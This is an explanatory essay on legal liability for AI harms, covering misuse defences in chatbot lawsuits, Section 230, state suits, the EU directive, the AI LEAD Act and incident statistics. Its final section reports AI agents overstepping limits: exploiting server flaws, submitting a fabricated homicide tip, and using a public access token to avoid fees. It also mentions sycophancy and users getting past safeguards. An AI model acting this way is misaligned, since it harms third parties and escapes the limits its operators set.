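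OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. No ruling on the motion had appeared in published reports by early December 2026.

OpenAI and Joshi seem to mean different things by foreseeing the attack. Joshi said publicly that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before, which is a claim that somebody would use ChatGPT to prepare a shooting. OpenAI's motion is about one man's plan. A company can foresee that somebody will do this without knowing about a particular person's plan, just as a car maker knows that some of its customers will drive drunk but not which ones.

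A duty to warn requires something close to knowledge of the particular danger, because a company can't warn a campus about a person it hasn't noticed. A duty to design safely depends on knowledge of the general kind of danger. If a chatbot should have stopped answering after a certain combination of questions, it doesn't matter that nobody at OpenAI had heard of Ikner. OpenAI's argument about what it knew is therefore a good answer to the claim that it should have called the police, but a much less complete one to the claim that it designed ChatGPT badly.

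Joshi still has to show that a better design would have changed the outcome. This will be very hard because much of the information was publicly available. It would be easier if ChatGPT had encouraged the user or combined scattered facts into a plan, which OpenAI denies.

In 1997 Florida's highest court held that a careless business could not reduce its share of liability by blaming the criminal who had shot a customer in its car park. The legislature changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but the change doesn't mention product makers. If the older rule applies to OpenAI, the gunman's crime will either defeat Joshi's claim completely, as a superseding cause, or not reduce the company's liability at all.

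### Where the defence is stronger

The misuse defence is stronger in the Florida State case than in Raine. The gunman was an adult accused of a deliberate crime against strangers, and courts are reluctant to hold anyone else liable for such crimes. OpenAI's lawyers can also blame him without criticising a dead child.

This advantage doesn't come from OpenAI's terms of service, whose cap on damages doesn't bind the families of the two men who died. A third-party victim also has no fault of her own that would reduce her damages.

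What a company knew about a user can matter more than how badly the user acted. In April 2026, families of people injured or killed in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to report it to the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If they can prove this, OpenAI can't make the argument it makes in Florida, even though the crime was just as deliberate.

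In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a suit over stalking, a woman suing as Jane Doe accuses OpenAI of negligent entrustment, a claim people usually bring against someone who lent a car to a drunk driver. The user's dangerousness is part of the case against OpenAI, because the more dangerous he appears, the more careless the company was to let him keep his account, provided it knew of the danger.

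OpenAI disputes that last point, saying it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. She sued on 9 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the chat logs. The order protected her quickly but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

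Some cases fit neither pattern. Emily Lyons's suit concerns a mentally ill man whom ChatGPT allegedly drove further into delusion before a murder-suicide. If the allegations are true, he is hard to call a bad actor in the ordinary sense, and his violence is hard to treat as a free choice unconnected with the conversations. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause her suit while a similar state case proceeded, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge did not rule on whether the claims were sound.

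### Section 230 and free speech

Internet companies often defeat lawsuits over what their users do without having to discuss misuse. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on a social network, she can generally sue him but not the network.

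A chatbot's user provides the question, and the model writes the answer. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal, says that Section 230 doesn't apply because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". The statute's wording supports him, since it defines a provider of information as anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it. A developer can reply that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. That argument may work for an answer that quotes a website, but it is unconvincing for advice written for one teenager about his own life.

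Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged the speeding that killed their sons. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned Snap's duty as a product maker and did not depend on anything a user had posted. The boys had misused a car, and arguably the app, but the feature was still Snap's own and not content from someone else.

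Free speech is the more promising defence for developers. Character Technologies compared Garcia's case with failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. One speaker in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argues that people should be able to create works without fearing liability for what "a tiny fraction of the audience" does. This constitutional version of the misuse argument protects novelists and songwriters for good reason, since people would publish little if they were liable for what their most disturbed readers did.

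But a songwriter writes the same song for every listener and knows nothing about any of them, while a chatbot can adapt its reply to what a user has just said about himself. Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was protected speech. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that even if it is speech, the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

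The two defences are awkward to combine, because a developer using Section 230 has to say that somebody else supplied the words, while a First Amendment defence would normally treat them as the developer's own. Character Technologies partly avoided this problem by relying on the public's right to receive speech, whoever the speaker is. OpenAI has evidently raised a free speech defence in Florida too, because Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply to it.

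### The states' suits

State attorneys general have found a way to sue OpenAI that makes misuse less relevant. Florida set the pattern with its suit of June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page for parents and responds, "Not so." Florida won an early procedural victory in September, when a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

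Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the number of suits is weak evidence of how many states reached this view independently. Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

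Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported that Dan Rayfield, the attorney general, said no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. A family suing over a death relies on a specific incident, but a state that accuses a company of deceiving consumers can concentrate on whether what the company told them was true. If a mother lets her son use ChatGPT because OpenAI has falsely told her it is safe for him, the company has misled her before he starts using it.

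OpenAI could still raise misuse as a defence by arguing that ChatGPT is safe for people who follow the rules, and that no reasonable parent takes a safety claim to cover a teenager who deliberately gets around the safeguards. Oregon seems to have anticipated this argument in its complaint, which alleges that users can easily bypass the protections in the version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and that this version didn't alert parents when a child asked about suicide or eating disorders. Parents want such protections because teenagers test limits, so if the protections are as easy to bypass as Oregon alleges, a teenager's success in getting past them is evidence for the state.

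In a statement after the October suits, OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and promised further safeguards. The courts have yet to examine whether these measures work.

The October complaints also cover harm for which there may be no misuser, since a developer can't reasonably blame a user for something the user never wanted the system to do. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states object to "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or otherwise act against their users' intentions, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested such agents.

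## Statutes on when a user's misconduct excuses the maker

Courts usually decide case by case how a user's wrongdoing affects a claim against the maker, but a legislature can settle the question in advance. Congress has done so for guns, in the maker's favour. The European Union has adopted nearly the opposite rule for products in general, including AI systems.

### The gun makers' shield

In October 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against the gun industry over crimes committed with its products. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), nobody may sue a maker, seller or trade association in any American court over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. The law has six exceptions:

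1. A victim may sue a seller whom a court has convicted of supplying a gun knowing that it would be used in a serious crime.
2. A victim may sue a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists of breaking a safety law.
3. A victim may sue a maker or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if this helped cause the harm.
4. A buyer may sue for breach of contract or warranty.
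5. An injured person may sue over a defect in design or manufacture, if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
6. The US Attorney General may enforce federal gun laws.

The exception for defects doesn't apply when someone commits a crime by deliberately firing the gun, because the law treats that act as the sole legal cause of the harm. If a maker leaves out a cheap lock that would have stopped a thief from firing a stolen pistol, the person the thief shoots can't use the exception, even if she can prove that the lock would have saved her.

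This makes the 2005 law the clearest legal form of the neutral-tool argument. For guns, Congress enacted the argument's weakest premise, that only the user is responsible.

Congress reasoned that the Constitution protects the right to own guns, that governments already regulate the industry heavily, and that lawsuits over other people's crimes could burden trade and destabilise other industries. The first two reasons are less persuasive for chatbots. The Constitution doesn't protect a right to own a chatbot, although it may protect some of what chatbots write, and AI developers, unlike gun makers, don't need a federal licence.

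The exceptions can help plaintiffs. Everytown Law (2026), the legal arm of a gun-control group, tells lawyers that plaintiffs "can and do win" against the industry. After Connecticut's highest court let families of people killed in the Newtown school shooting sue Remington over how it marketed its rifle, the company's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay them $73 million. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the law barred Mexico's suit against American gun makers over cartel violence. Some in Congress want a broader shield. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would tighten the definitions and make courts dismiss pending suits that the shield covers.

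If Congress copied the law for AI, the exception for negligent entrustment would probably matter more than it does for guns. The exception applies to sellers, and a gun maker usually sells to a wholesaler and never deals with the shooter. A company that runs its own chatbot deals with every user and may have a record of what users said they wanted to do.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law by then. With fewer than four months to go, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 states that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with draft laws. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private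 company.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, which are introductory explanations that guide courts, confirm that AI systems count, including those people use over the internet, and that their developers count as manufacturers. But the recitals also exclude "information", so a developer could still argue that a chatbot's answer is content and not part of the product.

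A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the recitals includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Their examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A teenager who turns to a homework chatbot in despair seems to fit. A user who commits murder fits less well, because another recital describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Developers will surely ask courts to apply the word "lawful" widely, but courts may not do so, because that recital is mainly about when an obvious malfunction proves a defect.

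Once a court finds that a defect helped cause the harm, a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the maker owes. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw. This is nearly the opposite of the American gun law, under which the criminal's act removes the maker's responsibility. But a developer owes nothing for a crime committed with its model if the model was as safe as the public could expect, because then there is no defect.

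A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install a security update. A user who got round a chatbot's safeguards and hurt himself could lose some or all of his compensation, but if he hurt a stranger, his conduct would not reduce the stranger's compensation.

European Union law doesn't let contracts or national laws limit a company's liability to an injured person, and the recitals specifically rule out financial ceilings. A $100 cap like those in American terms of service would have no effect on such a claim. A maker also can't escape liability by warning of every conceivable danger. It may still try to recover what it paid from the user afterwards, if national law allows.

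The directive covers only some kinds of harm: death, injury, and damage to property or to data that people don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, so a woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her would have a claim only if it damaged her health or caused one of the other listed harms. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

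The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, including for harms that product liability doesn't cover, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the idea has divided the centrist parties that support the Commission's president. One Green member argued that a product that causes harm shouldn't be called innovative, giving the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

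### Foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require the behaviour to be lawful.

Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers, must identify the risks that could arise from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and describe those risks in the instructions. These duties do not apply yet. Most general chatbots will fall outside them, although developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

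The provider states what the system is for, so it largely decides which uses count as misuse, but the AI Act doesn't let it ignore those uses. If schools are likely to use a system on children, the provider still has to deal with that risk, even if its instructions say "not for use on children".

Public authorities can enforce the duty, but a victim can't claim damages under the AI Act. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, courts must presume a defect if a product doesn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If courts treat the AI Act's duties as such rules, a provider that ignored a foreseeable misuse could find it harder to defend a later claim.

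### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). The bill would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product by declaring that AI systems are products, and it would give injured people a federal right to sue. A developer would be liable for careless design, and strictly liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". To win on a design defect, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

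The bill would also make some users liable. Its term "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system, contrary to its intended use, would be liable for the resulting harm as if they had developed it. Developers could influence what counts as misuse by stating what their systems are for, but this would only add the user as a defendant, not excuse the developer.

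The drafting is less clear about who pays when both are at fault. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. Joint and several liability normally means a victim can collect the whole award from either wrongdoer, but "portion" suggests each pays only its own share.

Under the bill, terms of service would be unenforceable if they waive a claimant's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. That would put contractual bans on class actions at risk, and probably the $100 liability caps too. The bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as emotional distress, so a woman shown in a forged picture would have a clearer claim than under the EU's directive.

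Durbin argues that the prospect of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, which points out that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin.

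The National Law Review raises the objection that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law. A developer might have to pay under a standard that didn't exist when it released its model. This objection is fair when applied to the new strict liability, but less fair when applied to careless design, because people can already sue for that under state law.

PolicySoup's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, lists referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the bill's latest step. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it by then.

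### Proposals to protect developers

In a four-page legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. The framework is a recommendation and does not itself change any law.

The administration's main reason is that a patchwork of state rules would make the country less competitive. The R Street Institute agrees in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, and worries that the most burdensome states, chiefly California and New York, will otherwise set the rules for everyone. This is a good argument for a single national standard, but not for this particular one, because Congress could end the patchwork just as well by making developers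 liable everywhere.

Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares the proposed protection to the gun makers' shield. Proskauer (2026) explains that the protection differs from Section 230 because it would limit state penalties for what others do with a model, rather than address who counts as a publisher.

The framework's protection for developers would depend on what "penalize" means. A fine is a penalty, but compensation that a jury awards to a widow may not be. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* notes that the framework would also keep general state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. The states' claims that OpenAI misled parents would therefore have a good chance of surviving. Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State shooting seems more likely to be blocked, because it concerns an adult accused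 of crimes against other adults. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* is right, on this point, to criticise the document as thin on details.

The Illinois General Assembly considered a different approach in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on its model, and follow the protocol before release. It would have lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had only been careless.

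Some of the harms on the list involve misuse, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon with a model's help. But the list also includes conduct by a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it. Then there may be no bad actor to blame, and the developer would have been protected anyway. So the bill can't be defended just by saying that users should answer for their own crimes. Its threshold is also odd, because a careless developer could be liable for an attack that killed or seriously injured 99 people but not for one that killed or seriously injured 100.

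OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that critics found the bill unusually permissive. The best argument for it is that developers would have had to publish and follow safety protocols in return for the liability shield. But each developer would have written its own protocol, and the bill listed topics to cover without setting a minimum safety standard.

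The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026). Illinois has since enacted another law, SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that SB 315 gives private individuals no right to sue. That doesn't by itself prevent an ordinary negligence claim.

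In 2025, California legislators proposed a milder form of protection in SB 813. The bill would have made courts presume that a developer was not liable if a state-designated private body had certified its model, though a victim could have rebutted the presumption with evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes that bill and sets out the general case against immunity: a company that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, and injured people have to bear losses that were not their fault.

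### California's ban on blaming the machine

AB 316 deals with a different excuse. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule addresses Joseph Pitt's complaint that people blame machines for their own choices, and it applies to users as well as developers.

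The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. As an example of an attempt, it cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounted fares for a funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

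Supporters said that those who profit from AI should also accept the risks, and that California should not wait decades for courts to reject the excuse. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim but feared that judges would exclude any evidence about what an AI system did, even evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to address this concern. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame.

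AB 316 doesn't stop misuse framing. OpenAI can't tell a California jury that ChatGPT acted by itself, but it can still argue that the user misused ChatGPT. The law may make that argument more attractive by removing an alternative.

### Sabotaged brakes under three sets of rules

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to damage the brakes of his neighbour's car so that they fail at speed. He names the car's model and says he wants her "off the road for good". The chatbot tells him how, he follows its instructions, and she suffers injuries that cost her $500,000. He has $40,000 in assets. She can prove that a reasonable safeguard would have blocked the request and that he could not have damaged the brakes without the chatbot's answer, and a jury would assign 30% of the fault to the developer.

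| | American gun law, copied for AI | EU directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does his crime excuse the developer? | Yes, unless an exception applies | No, if the chatbot was defective | No, if the misuse was foreseeable |
| Most the developer would pay | Nothing, unless an exception applies | $500,000 | $150,000 or $500,000 |
| Most the neighbour would receive | $40,000, unless an exception applies | $500,000 | $190,000 or $500,000 |

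If a law modeled on the gun law protected AI developers, proving that the chatbot lacked a safeguard would not help the victim, because the user's deliberate crime would count as the sole cause of her harm. She could try suing the developer for negligent entrustment, since the user had typed his purpose into the chatbot. The developer would reply that no employee had read the message. If the court accepted that defense, she could collect damages only from the user.

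Under the EU's directive, the developer would argue that the instructions were information and that sabotage is not a lawful use. If the court found a defect anyway, the developer would owe the full $500,000 and could then try to recover some of it from the man.

Under the AI LEAD Act, both would be liable, and her compensation would depend on how the court read "portion". If each paid only its share, the developer would owe $150,000 (30% of $500,000). The man would owe $350,000 but could pay only $40,000, so she would receive $190,000. If the court let her collect the whole award from either of them, she would receive all $500,000.

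## Safeguards against bad actors, and the harms they do not reach

In the example of the sabotaged brakes, the injured neighbour could prove that a reasonable safeguard would have blocked the request. Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures that developers take against harmful use. Most depend on an assumption about who the user is or what the user wants.

### What each safeguard assumes

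In refusal training, the developer teaches a model before release to decline certain requests, guided largely by the company's list of forbidden uses. Filters are separate programs that check what the user types, what the model writes, or both, and block anything that looks dangerous. Some protections are very narrow. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added measures aimed at people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not yet determined whether the model was capable enough to require them.

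Other safeguards apply to the user. A developer can ask for proof of identity or age, close an account, offer a powerful model only to customers it has vetted, or tell the police about a user who seems likely to hurt someone.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request shows that something is wrong |
| Filters | The request or the answer contains something recognisably dangerous |
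| Identity or age checks | Some people are more dangerous, or more at risk, and the developer can tell who they are |
| Account bans | The user has broken the rules and would do so again |
| Restricted release | People who would do harm are mostly outside the approved group |
| Reports to police | The user has committed a crime or may be planning one |

Some of these measures can also protect the user. An age check may keep a child out of a sexual conversation, and when a chatbot withholds suicide methods and suggests a hotline, the aim is to help the person asking. But bans and police reports are much better suited to dealing with fraudsters than with people in despair.

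### What a failed safeguard proves

Critics argue that a company that designs its safeguards around hostile users will neglect harm to ordinary users. They also argue that when a safeguard fails, such a company treats the failure as proof of the user's guilt.

The complaint about guilt has some basis in the lawsuits. OpenAI says that Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's warnings, and xAI accuses Terry Harwood of using "misleading prompts". Sometimes it is fair to infer guilt from a user's efforts to get around a safeguard. For example, a man who keeps rewording a refused request for a fake nude of his colleague knows that he isn't supposed to have it.

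How a user got past a safeguard is evidence about the safeguard as well as the user. If almost anyone could have done it, the developer built a weak safeguard. A developer that blames the user should be ready to show how much effort the bypass took, and how often people get the same answer without trying. The user's intent also matters. When a suicidal teenager ignores a warning, that is better evidence of distress than of malice.

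Harm can occur without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so, lists a case in which several chatbots allegedly endorsed suicide as a viable option during what the entry describes as a "non-adversarial" session of venting about mental health. The entry rests on a single report. If that report is accurate, the chatbots' developers cannot attribute the responses to a user bypassing safeguards.

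### Flattery, attachment and bad advice

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him messages through the television. He has not asked for anything forbidden. If the chatbot agrees with him, its answer contains no threat or dangerous instructions for a filter to catch, yet it may strengthen his delusion.

People often fail to notice this kind of agreement. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot answer. Participants readily objected to sexual role-play, false claims of authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary helpfulness. When asked who was responsible for the manipulation, some named companies and developers, others named the model or users, and many described the responsibility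 as shared or unclear.

The sample is small, and the participants read prepared scenarios. They also saw a neutral answer beside each manipulative one, which probably made the manipulation easier to spot. So people may well notice less flattery in their own conversations than the participants did in the study.

Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ibrahim and others, who found that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear) and less reliable. The effect was strongest when users expressed vulnerability. If this holds for commercial chatbots, a developer's training choices can harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

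Anthropic's researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found what they call reality distortion in about one in 1,300, according to The Biggish's *Anthropic finds AI assistants distort reality in 1-in-1,300 conversations, rates climbing*. The category includes cases where a user believes something false that the chatbot has made up. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would have about 7,700 such conversations. The figure doesn't show how many of those users were harmed. The researchers also found that this and related patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

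Emotional dependence is harder to judge, because it isn't always clear that the attachment is the harm. Shi and colleagues mention a 75-year-old man in China who grew so attached to an AI companion that his marriage nearly broke down. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) accept that companies can exploit people by manufacturing the appearance of care, but they criticize companies, regulators and clinicians for treating attachment to a chatbot as the user's mistake. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, many protested. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that the platform had drawn these people into continuous conversation, and that critics then treated their distress at losing it as delusion.

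This resembles misuse framing, except that it treats the user as foolish rather than malicious. It still shifts attention from the product to the user.

Bye and Kuhlmann want developers to protect users more, but they also object to protective measures, such as disclaimers and the removal of companion features, when these override the wishes of people who know they are talking to a chatbot. They are especially concerned about neurodivergent users, who may otherwise have nobody to talk to. Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how many users fit that description. But they are right that a developer can wrong some ordinary users by trying to protect others.

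Bad medical advice is a simpler case. Shi and colleagues note that expert review can often catch an incorrect treatment recommendation. The patient usually lacks the knowledge to do so. If a woman accurately describes the symptoms of a heart attack and a chatbot tells her to rest, none of the safeguards in the table would help her. She would need a more accurate model, or one that told her to go to hospital when in doubt, and only the developer could provide either.

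Developers also consider harms that do not come from hostile users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of how the models behave around violations of the usage policy and, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models themselves were misaligned. The complaint that developers neglect these other harms is more plausible as a claim that they give them too little priority. To test that claim properly, outsiders would need to know how much money and staff time companies spend on each kind of harm.

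### How much recorded harm is intentional

A safety programme built around bad actors would make sense if people intended nearly all the harm AI causes. Researchers have tried to classify both risks and actual incidents by intent, with quite different results.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects descriptions of AI risks from existing classifications. By March 2025 it contained 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The documents presented 34% of these risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and left the intent unclear for 31%. They attributed 39% to humans, 41% to AI systems and 20% to something else or to no clear cause. The collection has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*).

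These percentages roughly measure how much attention each risk gets in writing. They don't measure how much harm is intentional, because a risk that has never happened counts as much as one that happens daily. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 16% of the risks, and 71% of the documents discussed them. The category that includes overreliance and emotional dependence accounted for only 7%, and 49% of the documents discussed it. This gives some support to the complaint of neglect, at least in the literature. But failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 26% of the risks, more than misuse did.

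For actual events, the main source is the AI Incident Database. The table compares its figures with those for the described risks.

| What the figures cover | Intentional | Unintentional | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,612 risks described in documents | 34% | 35% | 31% |
| 100 incidents in an older sample | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| 988 incidents, sorted automatically | 42% | 57% | 1% |

The later set from the AI Incident Database contains 416 intentional incidents and 560 unintentional ones. The comparison with the older sample is rough because that sample used slightly different labels ("deliberate or expected" and "accident"). In the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of all reported incidents are now classified as intentional. Its timeline shows that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans.

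Cheap AI-generated fakes seem to explain much of the change. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents in the malicious-actor category. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. By August 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1,633.

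Under the MIT definition, an incident is intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the goal was a user's or a developer's. One of the examples is an AI system that someone, possibly a developer, has deliberately programmed to deceive. The "human" category also covers more than users, since it includes people who choose poor training data.

The counts for the two labels also don't match. The 988 incidents include 416 intentional ones, but only 281 with a human as the main cause and 8 with a cause labelled "other". So in at least 127 intentional incidents (416 − 281 − 8), the AI system was labelled as the main cause. Some of these may be cases where a person used AI to make a fake and the classifier labelled the tool as the cause instead of the person, so the main-cause label is not a reliable guide to who was to blame.

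All these incident counts depend on which events people report. The database relies on voluntary submissions, mostly of news stories, and a language model classifies them. The MIT project says its classifier agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns that the patterns are only indicative.

Incident counts probably understate harm without a bad actor. A fake video of a politician makes the news, but a lonely person's growing reliance on a chatbot usually doesn't, and nobody reports flattery they haven't noticed. Intentional harm also goes unreported, because fraud victims may be ashamed or may not know that the caller's voice was synthetic. It is hard to say which kind of harm is undercounted more. The counts also ignore severity, so a crude fake and a death each count as one incident.

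Despite these problems, the figures are hard to reconcile with the more extreme positions. Deliberate harm is common enough that developers would be negligent to ignore it, but hundreds of recorded incidents had no apparent bad actor.

### AI agents that nobody told to do harm

Misuse framing is hard to apply when an AI agent does harm while carrying out an innocent task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own tools.

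The best-known case began with a test on 18 July 2026, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. It left the name and contact details blank and submitted the form.

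Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

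Police ended up with a fabricated tip in a murder case even though nobody had misused Claude. Anthropic was running the test and did not want a false tip. It thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. If Anthropic is right, the incident doesn't fit the usual description of misalignment either, because the model had no harmful aim.

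In other cases, the model pursued a useful aim by a method it should not have used. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis, couldn't reach it, and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database "without paying the fee". Anthropic calls this sort of behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

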